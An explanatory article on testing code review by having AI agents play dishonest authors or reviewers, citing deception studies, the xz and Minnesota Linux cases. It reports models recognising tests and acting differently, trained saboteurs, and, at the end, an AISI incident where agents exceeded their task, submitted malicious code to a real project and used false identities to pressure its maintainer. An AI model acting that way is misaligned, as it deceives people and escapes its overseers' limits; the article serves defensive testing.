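# Testing code review with AI agents that play deceptive participants

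## What code review checks and why testers add a dishonest participant

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program, asks questions, and either accepts the change into the program or sends it back. Most software companies use code review, as do most open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. For decades, people wrote and reviewed the changes, but AI systems now write many of them and review many too.

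Reviewers spend most of their effort on honest mistakes, but occasionally an author tries to get a harmful change in, or a colleague knowingly approves one. A team that has only measured how well its review finds mistakes doesn't know how well it would handle deliberately harmful changes. One way to find out is to have an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as submitting code and posting comments) play a dishonest author or reviewer. An agent that testers have told or trained to do this is a simulated deceptive participant. Testers may use one in red teaming (an authorised exercise in which a team plays the adversary) or to gather evidence for an audit.

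### One pull request, from submission to merge

Take a website on which members of a public library reserve books. Each member can hold five reservations, and the library wants to allow ten. A developer, the author, edits a copy of the code and submits the edit as a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description for others to review. The description here might be "Raise the reservation limit from five to ten." Below it the reviewers see the diff, a display of the lines that the author took out and the lines that replace them:

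```
- if reservations < 5:
+ if reservations < 10:
      allow_booking()
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. With the change, the program accepts a booking from anyone with fewer than ten reservations.

Submitting a change usually starts the automated tests, small programs that run the changed code and compare its behaviour with what the project expects. One test might create a member with nine reservations and check that a tenth goes through. The tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down. A reviewer may also check whether the help page still gives the limit as five, or whether the library really agreed to ten.

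METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much that wider reading adds by asking four maintainers of three open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written pull requests. The tasks came from a benchmark that accepts a change if it passes automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed, because they did not do their main job, broke other code, or contained poor code.

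A maintainer looks after a project and has the right to merge proposed changes, making them part of the program. Approval rules limit when a merge can happen. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, a project can require a set number of approving reviews from people with sufficient permissions. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, and a project can choose to cancel an approval whenever the author adds new code after it. Owners and administrators can still merge without any approval, so these rules restrict ordinary contributors much more than they restrict the people in charge. The tests, the reviewers (AI and human) and the approval rules make up the review pipeline.

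### AI reviewers in late 2026

In March 2026, AI agents wrote the first drafts of 17% of pull requests on GitHub. By September the share had passed 40%, or 110 million pull requests in one month, according to the GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Human reading has not sped up to match. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Osmani argues that review used to keep pace because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it.

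*60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub in March. A project can set a rule that makes GitHub automatically request a Copilot review of each pull request. Since late August, GitHub (2026) has extended these automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. AI can therefore both write and review a change without a person requesting the review.

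Copilot also now has several AI reviewers examine the same change independently and merges their findings into one review. Reviews run at one of three levels of effort. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the following figures from GitHub's own trials.

| Level | Reviewers | How Copilot combines the findings | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
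|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four | By vote: enough reviewers must flag the same issue | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three | A further AI reviewer checks them | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight, across three models | A further AI reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Part of the estimated gap between levels could come from the code rather than the reviewers, because GitHub tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside the company, but Max only on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. There is stronger evidence for using several models, which helps because different models miss different things. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, with a budget of $3 per review, two models from different companies together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the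 best single-model setup.

Testers of such a system need to know which version did the review. The default review level is Balanced, which GitHub changed in early November to use three reviewer models and another model to combine their findings. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) lists this change among minor improvements. Eleven days later, a second notice with the same title, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), introduced an Adaptive setting, under which Copilot assesses the complexity and risk of each pull request and picks the level. Two test changes in the same project may now get reviews of quite different depth. Each review shows the level that Adaptive chose, and it would help testers to record it.

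Finding a fault is one power and letting a change in is another. By default, as GitHub explains in its instructions for Copilot, the assistant leaves a "Comment" review, which has no bearing on the required number of approvals. That default still holds, but since 1 September 2026 administrators have been able to change it. With the option on, Copilot can submit an approval that counts towards a merge like a colleague's, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview, and administrators can switch it on for a whole organisation or a single project, or restrict it to certain files. New code cancels Copilot's approval just as it cancels a person's. (Help text from before September, some of it still in circulation, has Copilot's reviews never counting.)

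An AI reviewer's approval can count towards the approvals a project requires if an administrator has allowed it. Some organisations don't want this. The UK's Ministry of Justice, for example, tells its developers that Copilot's feedback is advisory and does not replace the existing approval process. If AI approvals don't count, a reviewer that falls for a deception gives a misleading opinion to a human, who may or may not follow it. If they do count and the project requires only one approval, the same failure can satisfy that requirement before any person has read the change.

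A developer who asks Copilot for a change cannot give the required approval for it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says another reviewer must do so, which stops one person from acting as both author and approver through an AI. GitHub's September notice contains no separate rule for a pull request that Copilot both wrote and reviewed, so a tester would need to check how the project handles one.

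### What ordinary tests take for granted

Most published tests of AI reviewers measure how well they find bugs in changes from real projects. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) took 350 pull requests on which human reviewers had commented and counted how many of the humans' points the AI reviewers also raised. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), the 219-change benchmark that GitHub used, drew on several sources to establish which issues each change had. Qodo, a company that sells an AI reviewer, injected defects into 100 real pull requests, 580 issues in total, and compared its product with seven others.

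These are sensible ways to test whether a reviewer notices mistakes, but the pull requests come from people who, as far as anyone knows, wanted their changes to work and described them in good faith. A reviewer that believes the description does no worse on such a test. It may even do better, since a truthful description quickly explains what the code should do. The final score can't distinguish a reviewer that checked the description from one that trusted it, because their results would differ only when the description was false.

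Voting among four reviewers helps when they make different mistakes, because three can outvote the one that is wrong. But all four read the same pull request, so a false statement that misleads one could easily mislead the others in the same way, and the vote would then give little protection. Testers can't measure how often this happens with a benchmark in which every author is honest.

The xz Utils case of 2024 is the best-known real example of a dishonest participant. xz Utils is a free data-compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Starting in 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent useful changes to the project's overstretched maintainer. Other accounts pressed him to share the work, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to merge changes and publish releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran them.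 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating unusually slow logins and made it public on 29 March. The same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told users to return to an earlier, uncompromised version. In April two open-source foundations, OpenSSF and OpenJS, warned that the attempt might not be isolated. Review did not catch the backdoor and had little chance to, because whoever ran the account already had a maintainer's powers.

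### Planted fault, dishonest author, dishonest reviewer

Testers can add three different things to a review, and they are easy to confuse. The library's pull request can serve as an example for all three.

If the testers change "fewer than ten" in the new line to "ten or fewer", a member with ten reservations can book an eleventh. This is a planted fault, a defect that the testers insert at a known location. The description still honestly explains what the change is for. If the fault gets through, nobody had written an automated test for a member who already holds ten reservations, and no reviewer read the line closely enough. A planted fault on its own checks these two parts of the pipeline, and Qodo's benchmark is of this kind. A tired developer could have made the same mistake, so the result shows how well the pipeline catches carelessness but not whether it catches deception.

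In the next test, the faulty line stays the same, but an AI agent plays a deceptive author. The description now falsely claims that the author tried the booking page with ten reservations and that it refused an eleventh. If a reviewer asks about this, the agent stands by the claim. The test now checks whether reviewers and maintainers try the case themselves, ask for evidence, or accept the author's word. The automated tests don't use the description, so they should give the same result as before. Any fall in the number of faults caught must then come from the readers, human or AI. This reasoning holds only if the fault stays the same. If the agent could also choose the fault, it might pick one that is harder to see, and the testers couldn't tell how much of the fall the lie caused.

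In the third arrangement, the author is honest and unaware of the fault, and the dishonest participant is a reviewer. This reviewer approves a change it knows is faulty, or insists that nothing is wrong when another reviewer correctly objects. Unlike the critic agents in some AI systems, which disagree in order to help, it aims to let the fault through. Its approval tests the project's rules on how many approvals a change needs, whose approvals count, and whether one bad approval is enough. Its comments test the other reviewers, who may drop a sound objection after a colleague dismisses it. Where another AI reviewer combines the findings of several others, as in Copilot's Balanced and Max levels, it may have to decide which of them to believe.

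A product's design determines whom a dishonest reviewer can reach. When someone replies to one of Copilot's comments, GitHub shows the reply to other people but not to Copilot. A false reassurance in such a reply could sway the human maintainer but would have no direct effect on Copilot, so a tester using these replies would be measuring the maintainer's resistance to social pressure rather than Copilot's.

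The xz Utils account both wrote changes and had the power to accept them. A test can give one participant both roles, and for some projects that is the most important threat. But if the faulty change is accepted, testers can't tell from the result alone whether the reviewers believed a dishonest author or the approval rules gave one participant too much power, and these problems need different fixes. Testing each role separately first lets testers distinguish between them.

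## Choosing the simulated participant and judging how realistic it is

A dishonest participant can be as simple as one prewritten comment or as elaborate as a model retrained to sabotage code. Elaborate participants cost more and are harder to control, so testers do best to choose their question first and then use the simplest participant that lets them answer it.

### Matching the participant to the question

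If the library's developers only want to know whether a reviewer notices the planted fault in the new reservation limit, they don't need an actor, just reviewers who don't know which changes contain a fault. An AI agent that wrote a new description for every run would make the runs harder to compare, since a reviewer might miss the fault in one run only because its description was more reassuring.

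Testers who want to know whether a dishonest colleague's approval changes the review decision can often use a fixed message. They write one approving comment and post it on a random half of the faulty changes. The other half is the comparison arm, the runs without deception against which they measure the deceptive ones. A fixed message can't answer an objection that nobody foresaw, so the testers need a participant that can argue if they want to find out whether a maintainer who has spotted the fault gives way in an argument. One option is a role-played deceiver, an AI agent that gets its dishonest role from instructions alone.

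Permissions mainly determine whether the approval rules hold when one approver is dishonest. If the project requires two approvals and the dishonest reviewer supplies one, the merge should stay blocked however persuasive that reviewer is. A tester can check this by approving a change in a copy of the project with the same settings. An agent is useful only if the testers also want to know whether a dishonest approver would find a gap in the rules that the testers had missed.

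### Scripts, role-players, trained saboteurs and people

Testers can also use a trained saboteur, a model trained to misbehave without being told to, or ask a person to play the part. Anthropic has made some trained saboteurs for its own tests.

| Participant | Repeatability | Cost | Realism | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripted messages | Exact | Lowest | Good for a single comment, poor once anyone replies | Low, since the testers know every word in advance |
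| Role-played deceiver | Same instructions, different behaviour in each run | Model fees, plus time to read what the agent did | Can argue and adapt, but only plays a part | May act in ways the instructions didn't foresee |
| Trained saboteur | The tendency persists, the behaviour varies | High: the training, then checks that it worked | Needs no order to misbehave, though its motive stays unclear | Misbehaviour doesn't end when the instructions do |
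| Human actor | Varies from person to person | High: pay, briefing and time | Knows how people talk, but is also acting | Can damage trust between real colleagues |

Only parts of this comparison rest on experiments. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting lies in language models, used both role-play and trained models. For the role-play, the researchers told a model to lie about trivia questions it had answered correctly under neutral instructions. In half the cases, they also told it to stick to the lie if challenged. They used these lies mainly to compare detectors. The trained models gave stronger evidence that the model believed something other than what it said. In code review, a role-played deceiver is probably also good enough to compare two review set-ups, or one set-up before and after a rule change, but weaker evidence about a model that deceives for reasons of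 its own.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model told to play a deceiver may just be following instructions in a fictional setting. They argue that training a model to deceive leaves much the same doubt about what it believes and wants, because it may have learned something closer to a reflex. They compare such a model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned that whining opens doors, and isn't trying to make the owner believe anything.

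In some tests, the participant's motive makes no difference. If the pull request falsely claims that the booking page refused an eleventh reservation, the reviewer reads the same claim whether it comes from a script, a learned habit or a deliberate attempt to deceive. Motive starts to matter once the reviewer pushes back. A participant with only a learned habit would probably repeat itself, while one that was trying to change the reviewer's mind would try something else. Testing a pipeline against the first kind of participant therefore does not establish that it would withstand the second.

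### Two early simulations

*AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which simulates peer review at a machine-learning conference, is one of the closest published parallels to a simulated dishonest code reviewer. GPT-4 agents played authors, reviewers and area chairs. An area chair leads the discussion of a paper and decides whether to accept it. The simulation used 523 real submissions to the ICLR conference from 2020 to 2023. Three reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 10, the author replied, the reviewers discussed the paper and could change their ratings, and the area chairs accepted 32% of papers. In the baseline runs, the reviewers had no particular character. In other runs, the instructions made one or more reviewers malicious, careless or expert, for example. The project cost about $2,780 in model fees.

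Final ratings averaged 5.11 in the baseline, 4.37 with one malicious reviewer and 3.35 with three. The malicious reviewers had much more effect through their own ratings than through persuasion. When there was one, its rating averaged 3.25, and combining that with two unaffected ratings of 5.11 would already lower the average to 4.49. The rest of the drop came from the two honest reviewers, whose ratings fell by 0.14 during the discussion, whereas in the baseline they rose by 0.06. With two malicious colleagues, the one honest reviewer's rating fell by 0.10 but still finished at 5.11, the same as the baseline.

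The accept-or-reject decisions are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues report that reviewers' biases changed 37.1% of them, a figure that comes from runs with one malicious reviewer. But swapping in a knowledgeable reviewer changed 32%, and swapping in a well-meaning one changed 13%. (Two area chairs who each accepted 32% of papers at random would disagree on about 44%.) Much of the 37.1% may therefore come simply from replacing a reviewer. A code-review test can have the same problem, and a comparison arm in which one honest reviewer replaces another would show how many decisions change without any deception.

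The malicious reviewers marked papers down, which is the opposite of what a dishonest approver does, and a model may not be equally good at both roles. Jin and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but dropped them because content filters removed important criticism or because the models scored too generously. A model that scores too generously is a poor malicious critic but might be a believable lax approver. One sign of realism is that in 77% of 100 sampled papers, at least three of the simulated reviewers' four main points matched points that human reviewers had made. However, the researchers did not compare the simulated outcomes with real ones, and the study does not show that people who sabotage peer review behave like the malicious agents.

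*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing systems in which several AI agents share a task, making one agent at a time faulty without telling the others. The tasks were arithmetic puzzles, translation, judging which of two texts was better, and 164 short programming problems. Scores out of 100 fell most on the programming problems, by 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging texts and 4.7 for translation. The average loss was 23.7 points in teams where agents passed work down a line, 10.5 where they talked as equals, and 5.5 where one agent ranked above the others.

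The researchers made agents faulty in two ways, which gives a rare direct comparison of scripts with role-play. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made mistakes itself, or kept the agent honest and used a separate program to insert errors into its messages before the other agents read them. Inserting errors gave the researchers exact control over, for instance, the share of lines with an error. Role-play was less dependable. When the agents ran on GPT-3.5, some produced no errors, and others lost track of their role as the conversation grew longer and fixed the mistakes when their colleagues asked. Inserted errors did slightly more damage than role-play, 12.1 points against 11.4.

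With GPT-4o, a more capable model, the order reversed. Role-play lowered the teams' performance by 18.2 points, and injected errors lowered it by 11.3. The damage from injected errors had hardly changed, so role-play probably did more harm because GPT-4o played the part better, not because the teams had become much more fragile. Testing these teams only with the GPT-3.5 role-players would have made them look safer than they were.

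An injected error that is too obvious can improve the review it is meant to test. In some cases, an obvious mistake prompted another agent to ask for a correction, and the rewritten code also fixed a mistake that had been there from the start.

The faulty agents in the main experiments did the work while others checked it, so they resemble dishonest authors more than dishonest reviewers. One result is still relevant to review. On the programming problems, a role-played faulty agent cut one team's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and an additional agent that checked and corrected every message brought it back to 74.4. These problems were small exercises with clear right answers, which makes them very different from a pull request to a large project.

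The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later work has used similar designs. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, describes research that simulates peer review to study it, and *CABAL* (2026) uses agents to study reviewers who collude when bidding for papers to review. In software, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) puts a covertly hostile agent into a simulated team, sometimes as the code reviewer. *Chimera* (2025) uses teams of agents to simulate insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access.

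### Lies on request and lies without one

Tests in which an AI agent plays a deceptive participant can show what happens to a lie in code review, but not how often an AI author would lie unprompted.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. Each scenario gave the model a fact and then a question about it. Some instructions told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to. A second model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for fabrication (stating something false) and for omission (leaving out something relevant). Fabrication averaged 92.8 when the model was told to deceive and 6.2 when it only had an incentive. The gap was smaller for omission, which averaged 80.2 with the instruction and 49.7 with the incentive alone.

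This result comes from one independent researcher testing one older model, and the scoring model sometimes counted a harmless gap as an omission, so 49.7 may be too high. Without an order to deceive, the tested model seldom made things up but quite often left things out. If that pattern holds more widely, it matters for the choice of lie, because the invented booking test in the library's pull request would be the rarer kind. A reviewer who always asks for evidence might catch that lie but still miss an author who knows about a problem and doesn't mention it.

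An experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows that testing a safeguard on instructed lies can be misleading. A detector that reads a model's internal activity distinguished instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but it was often close to guessing on lies the model told without being instructed to.

### Refusals and poor acting

The agent has to agree to play a deceptive participant. Developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful, and a request to mislead colleagues about faulty code may well look harmful. If the agent refuses, the review has no deception to catch, and a tester who counts the run as a success makes the pipeline look safer than it is.

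An agent that agrees to play a deceptive participant may still deceive poorly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to play 800 fictional characters. An AI grader started from 5 and deducted marks whenever the model fell out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for the villains. "Deceitful" was among the traits the models played worst, and they often replaced scheming with open insults and threats. Skill as a chatbot helped little, and one Claude model that tied for first on a popular ranking of chat models came 14th of 18 at playing villains. Extra reasoning before answering didn't help either.

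Playing a dishonest author in code review takes much less acting than playing a character in a novel, and may require only a calm, false sentence. But an author who turns hostile when questioned is easy to distrust, and reviewers who resist that author may not resist a smoother one. The model that ranks highest in general isn't necessarily the best for this role. Yi and colleagues tested models from 2025, so a tester would want to try current ones.

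The agent's statements in conversation may not match the code it produces. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) found that a model can correctly state a program's security requirements but leave them out of its code. This is a reason to be wary of an agent's own account of its work, although the study did not involve deception. An agent may report that it submitted a faulty change when the change was actually sound, in which case the reviewers were right to approve it.

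Long deceptions are harder still to simulate. The xz Utils account spent more than two years earning trust. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) points out that most studies assume, without checking, that a simulated character stays the same throughout a conversation. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) says that language models still struggle to reproduce continuous behaviour over long periods. The GPT-3.5 agents that stopped acting faulty did so within a single conversation. A short test can show how reviewers treat a newcomer who lies, but not how they would treat someone whose good work they have been merging for two years, and they may well check that person less.

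### Models that recognise the test

Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

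A role-played deceiver's instructions usually make clear that it is playing a part, so it has little left to detect. Test recognition is a greater problem with the other AI systems involved. A trained saboteur that suspects a test may behave well, which leaves the reviewers with no sabotage to catch. An AI reviewer that suspects a test may read more carefully than usual. Both make the pipeline look safer than it is. Recognising a test can also make the pipeline look less safe than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse when it can tell that its actions have no real consequences, so an AI reviewer might approve a change that it would have stopped in a real project.

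It is uncertain how often any of this happens, because Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work from this year in which models that remarked on being in a test behaved much as they did when they made no such remark. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Even so, the paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

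### When the deceiver and the reviewer share a model

Testers may build the deceiver on the same model as the AI reviewer, perhaps because they already pay for it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with AI agents, concedes that a model family that both writes and reviews code may fail to flag the weaknesses it tends to produce. The paper does not measure this risk, but the risk is consistent with GitHub's finding that reviewers from two companies together caught more critical bugs than the best single-model set-up.

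If the deceptive agent and the reviewer run on the same model and share its blind spots, the agent's faults will tend to be ones the reviewer misses, and the review pipeline will look weaker than it would against most other authors. But a shared model can also hide a weakness, because there may be kinds of fault that it would neither introduce as an author nor catch as a reviewer, and these would never come up in the test. Running some of the tests with a deceptive agent built on another company's model would help to distinguish these two effects. If a project's developers use one model for both writing and reviewing code, the test should also measure the effect of the shared blind spots.

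### Language models in place of people

Simulated participants often stand in for people, such as a dishonest contributor or the maintainer whom the contributor tries to fool. The best recent comparison of simulators with people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators play customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. They all dealt with the same AI service agent, which succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

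The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all the details at once and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When the researchers wrote a more human character into one model's instructions, some of its behavior improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

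A deceiver with these manners might volunteer damaging information or give way at the first objection, which would make the review look stronger than it is. Its long, courteous explanations might also win over a reviewer who would have questioned a real contributor's two-word reply, which would make the review look weaker than it is. The results come from customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to coding. The people in their study were also acting, as a human actor in a code-review test would be.

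Even within customer service, the errors don't always go in the same direction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Changing only the model that simulated the user moved success rates by up to nine percentage points. If a code-review test has a similar margin, a five-point difference between two pipelines tested with different deceivers is weak evidence that one pipeline is better.

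When language models play the maintainers, they may show effects that people wouldn't. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a comparison based on 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a dishonest colleague's approval sways simulated maintainers, it may or may not sway real ones. Hullman and colleagues consider such simulations useful for exploring ideas and choosing which studies to run, but think that confirming a result requires human data.

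Simulated people can also be too much alike. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that a simulation can get an average right while understating how much people differ. This is a serious flaw when a project requires only one approval, because a dishonest author needs to convince only the most trusting maintainer. If the simulated maintainers all behaved like the average one, the test would leave that person out and make the project look safer than it is.

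Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. The human results need some scrutiny too. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), many of the human participants made few or no edits, and the researchers were unsure whether the simulation or the experiment was closer to the truth. Someone paid to play a maintainer for half an hour may likewise approve a change that a real maintainer, who would have to fix it later, would send back.

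## Protecting people and projects outside the test

Testers could send faulty changes to real maintainers without warning them, instead of using simulated ones. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota did this in August 2020 with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kernel developers were still dealing with the consequences in 2022.

### The University of Minnesota patches

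Kernel developers propose changes by emailing each other patches, which serve the same purpose as pull requests. The Minnesota group had contributed about 400 bug fixes since 2018. For a new paper, two of its members wrote patches with deliberate flaws to see whether maintainers would accept them. They told nobody in the project and used two invented names, which broke the kernel's rules for contributors.

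The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, later traced five patches to these names. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Lu, 2021), written by one of the researchers, quotes the board's report in full and confirms its findings. One of the five patches was a genuine attempt at a fix that the researchers accidentally sent under a false name. Maintainers and reviewers rejected three flawed patches. One reviewer assumed the sender was a beginner and explained how to correct the code, but never got a reply.

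The last patch went into the kernel. The researchers had meant it to be faulty too, but they misunderstood the code and wrote a valid change. They asked the maintainer about it only after it was accepted, which would have been too late to keep out a faulty patch.

US universities have ethics boards that must approve research on people before it begins. The Minnesota researchers did not consult theirs until late 2020, months after sending the patches and after the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had accepted their paper. In its statement on the affair, IEEE S&P (2021) admitted that one reviewer had briefly raised an ethical concern and that nobody had followed it up. When outsiders objected in November, the conference's chairs sent the researchers to the university's ethics board, which decided that the study was not research on human subjects. The conference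 kept the paper because of that decision. Its committee later concluded that the researchers had told the ethics board too little about the experiment and should have consulted it before they started.

In April 2021, after seven months of silence, the group sent another batch of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected that the experiment had resumed and asked other developers to reject everything from the university. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote, according to ITPro's *Security researchers criticised for project that deliberately added vulnerabilities to Linux*. He seems to have been wrong about the new patches. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), they were honest but poor work from a later project. A notice he posted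 later that month accused the university's contributors in general of bad faith. Cook (2021), a member of the advisory board writing in the same email thread as Lu, agreed that the notice should have separated deliberate flaws from honest mistakes.

Nobody outside the group could be sure which of its earlier changes were made in good faith, so more than 80 developers helped re-examine 435 of them. They found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Other developers had already fixed another 25, and the remaining 22 were mostly obsolete or older than the research group.

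The kernel's review had let through more than 60 faulty changes over the years, nearly all of them apparently honest mistakes, but it stopped all three deliberately faulty ones. This doesn't show that reviewers are better at catching sabotage than mistakes, because three patches are very few and the experts disagreed about why maintainers had rejected them. The advisory board thought that review had worked as intended, while the conference committee noted that the maintainers had various reasons, not necessarily related to the bugs. Kroah-Hartman (2025), in *Trust and the Linux kernel*, said "We got lucky" after telling an audience that the development model works.

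On 23 April 2021, the Linux Foundation asked the University of Minnesota to identify every flawed patch and to withdraw any research whose subjects had not consented beforehand. It also asked that any future experiment on people have ethics review and, normally, the subjects' consent before it begins. The researchers apologised the next day for wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission" (letter in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*). They withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the conference's planned vote on retracting it. The conference committee concluded that the paper broke the ethical standard for computer-security research in the US and that its experiments did not convincingly support its main claims.

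Relations took longer to mend. Kroah-Hartman recounts that in November 2021 a Minnesota professor asked whether the group could start sending patches again, and he and Cook said no. Patches arrived anyway in December, and developers found they were incorrect. In February 2022, the university admitted that it had never held the ethics training it had promised. In April, it brought in a kernel developer to help.

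### The argument over covert tests

Some developers thought the experiment was worth doing. Christoph Hellwig, whose message appears in Viro (2021), said that a demonstration of this kind of attack was long overdue, especially as malice is so hard to tell from ordinary incompetence. A commenter in *U of Minnesota contributed bugs on purpose to Kernel*, a forum thread, compared the researchers to secret shoppers and asked whether Kroah-Hartman expected hackers to give him notice too. They have a point, because a maintainer who expects a test will probably read more carefully than usual, and the testers may then measure more care than a real attacker would meet.

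The kernel developer James Morris objected that there had been no consent and no coordination (his reply appears in Brauner, 2021). In the discussion below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader said that his employer also tests staff without asking each of them, by regularly sending fake phishing emails (fraudulent messages that tempt people to click a link). Another answered that someone senior will have authorised that exercise, and that employees have probably accepted terms of use that cover it. Nobody with authority over the kernel had authorised the Minnesota patches.

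One of the researchers who first complained to the conference allowed for rare exceptions to consent in academic work. If asking for consent would defeat research that serves an overriding public interest, an independent committee can supervise the research closely instead. But researchers can't decide for themselves that their experiment qualifies.

The kernel's current rules are stricter. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* allow anyone to study the project's public code and messages, but experiments on developers require full disclosure to each developer involved and their explicit agreement. The guidelines prohibit misleading contributions to discussions as well as deliberately flawed patches, so they cover dishonest reviewers as well as dishonest authors.

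For a realistic test, the reviewers must not know which change is deceptive, but someone responsible for them can know that a test is taking place. In a company, a manager can authorise the test and keep the date secret. Volunteers on an open-source project have no employer who can agree for them, so testers have to ask them individually. They might ask each volunteer to agree to receive some deceptive changes over the next few months, without saying which or when. The volunteers would still be somewhat more alert than usual, so the review would look a little stronger than it is.

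The conference committee suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, which it thought would have been at least as good scientifically and much less likely to do harm. People who join such an experiment know they are being studied, so the test loses some realism. A commissioner who wants to test volunteers has to accept that loss, because the alternative is to use people who never agreed to take part.

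Secrecy doesn't guarantee realism either. The Minnesota researchers accidentally sent a patch under one of their invented names, James Bond. Other developers realised the name was false before a maintainer got to the patch, and the maintainer ignored it.

### An agent that involved a real maintainer

Testers who use an AI participant can involve outsiders without meaning to. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent attempts hacking tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took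 the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it says that several came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

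AISI was measuring hacking ability, not testing code review. The maintainer had not agreed to take part, and nobody had told the agent to deceive or trained it to sabotage. The maintainer's refusal is one real example of review stopping a dishonest author, but it can't show how often review would do so.

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence in pursuing a difficult goal, which led it to try deceiving people as one way to reach it. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the behaviour worse by leading the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

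The set-up made this possible. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. It did not tell the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

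The incident involved a small number of events under unusual conditions, and AISI cannot say how likely similar events are elsewhere. It also doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed they were part of a fictional scenario, and the evidence so far is mixed.

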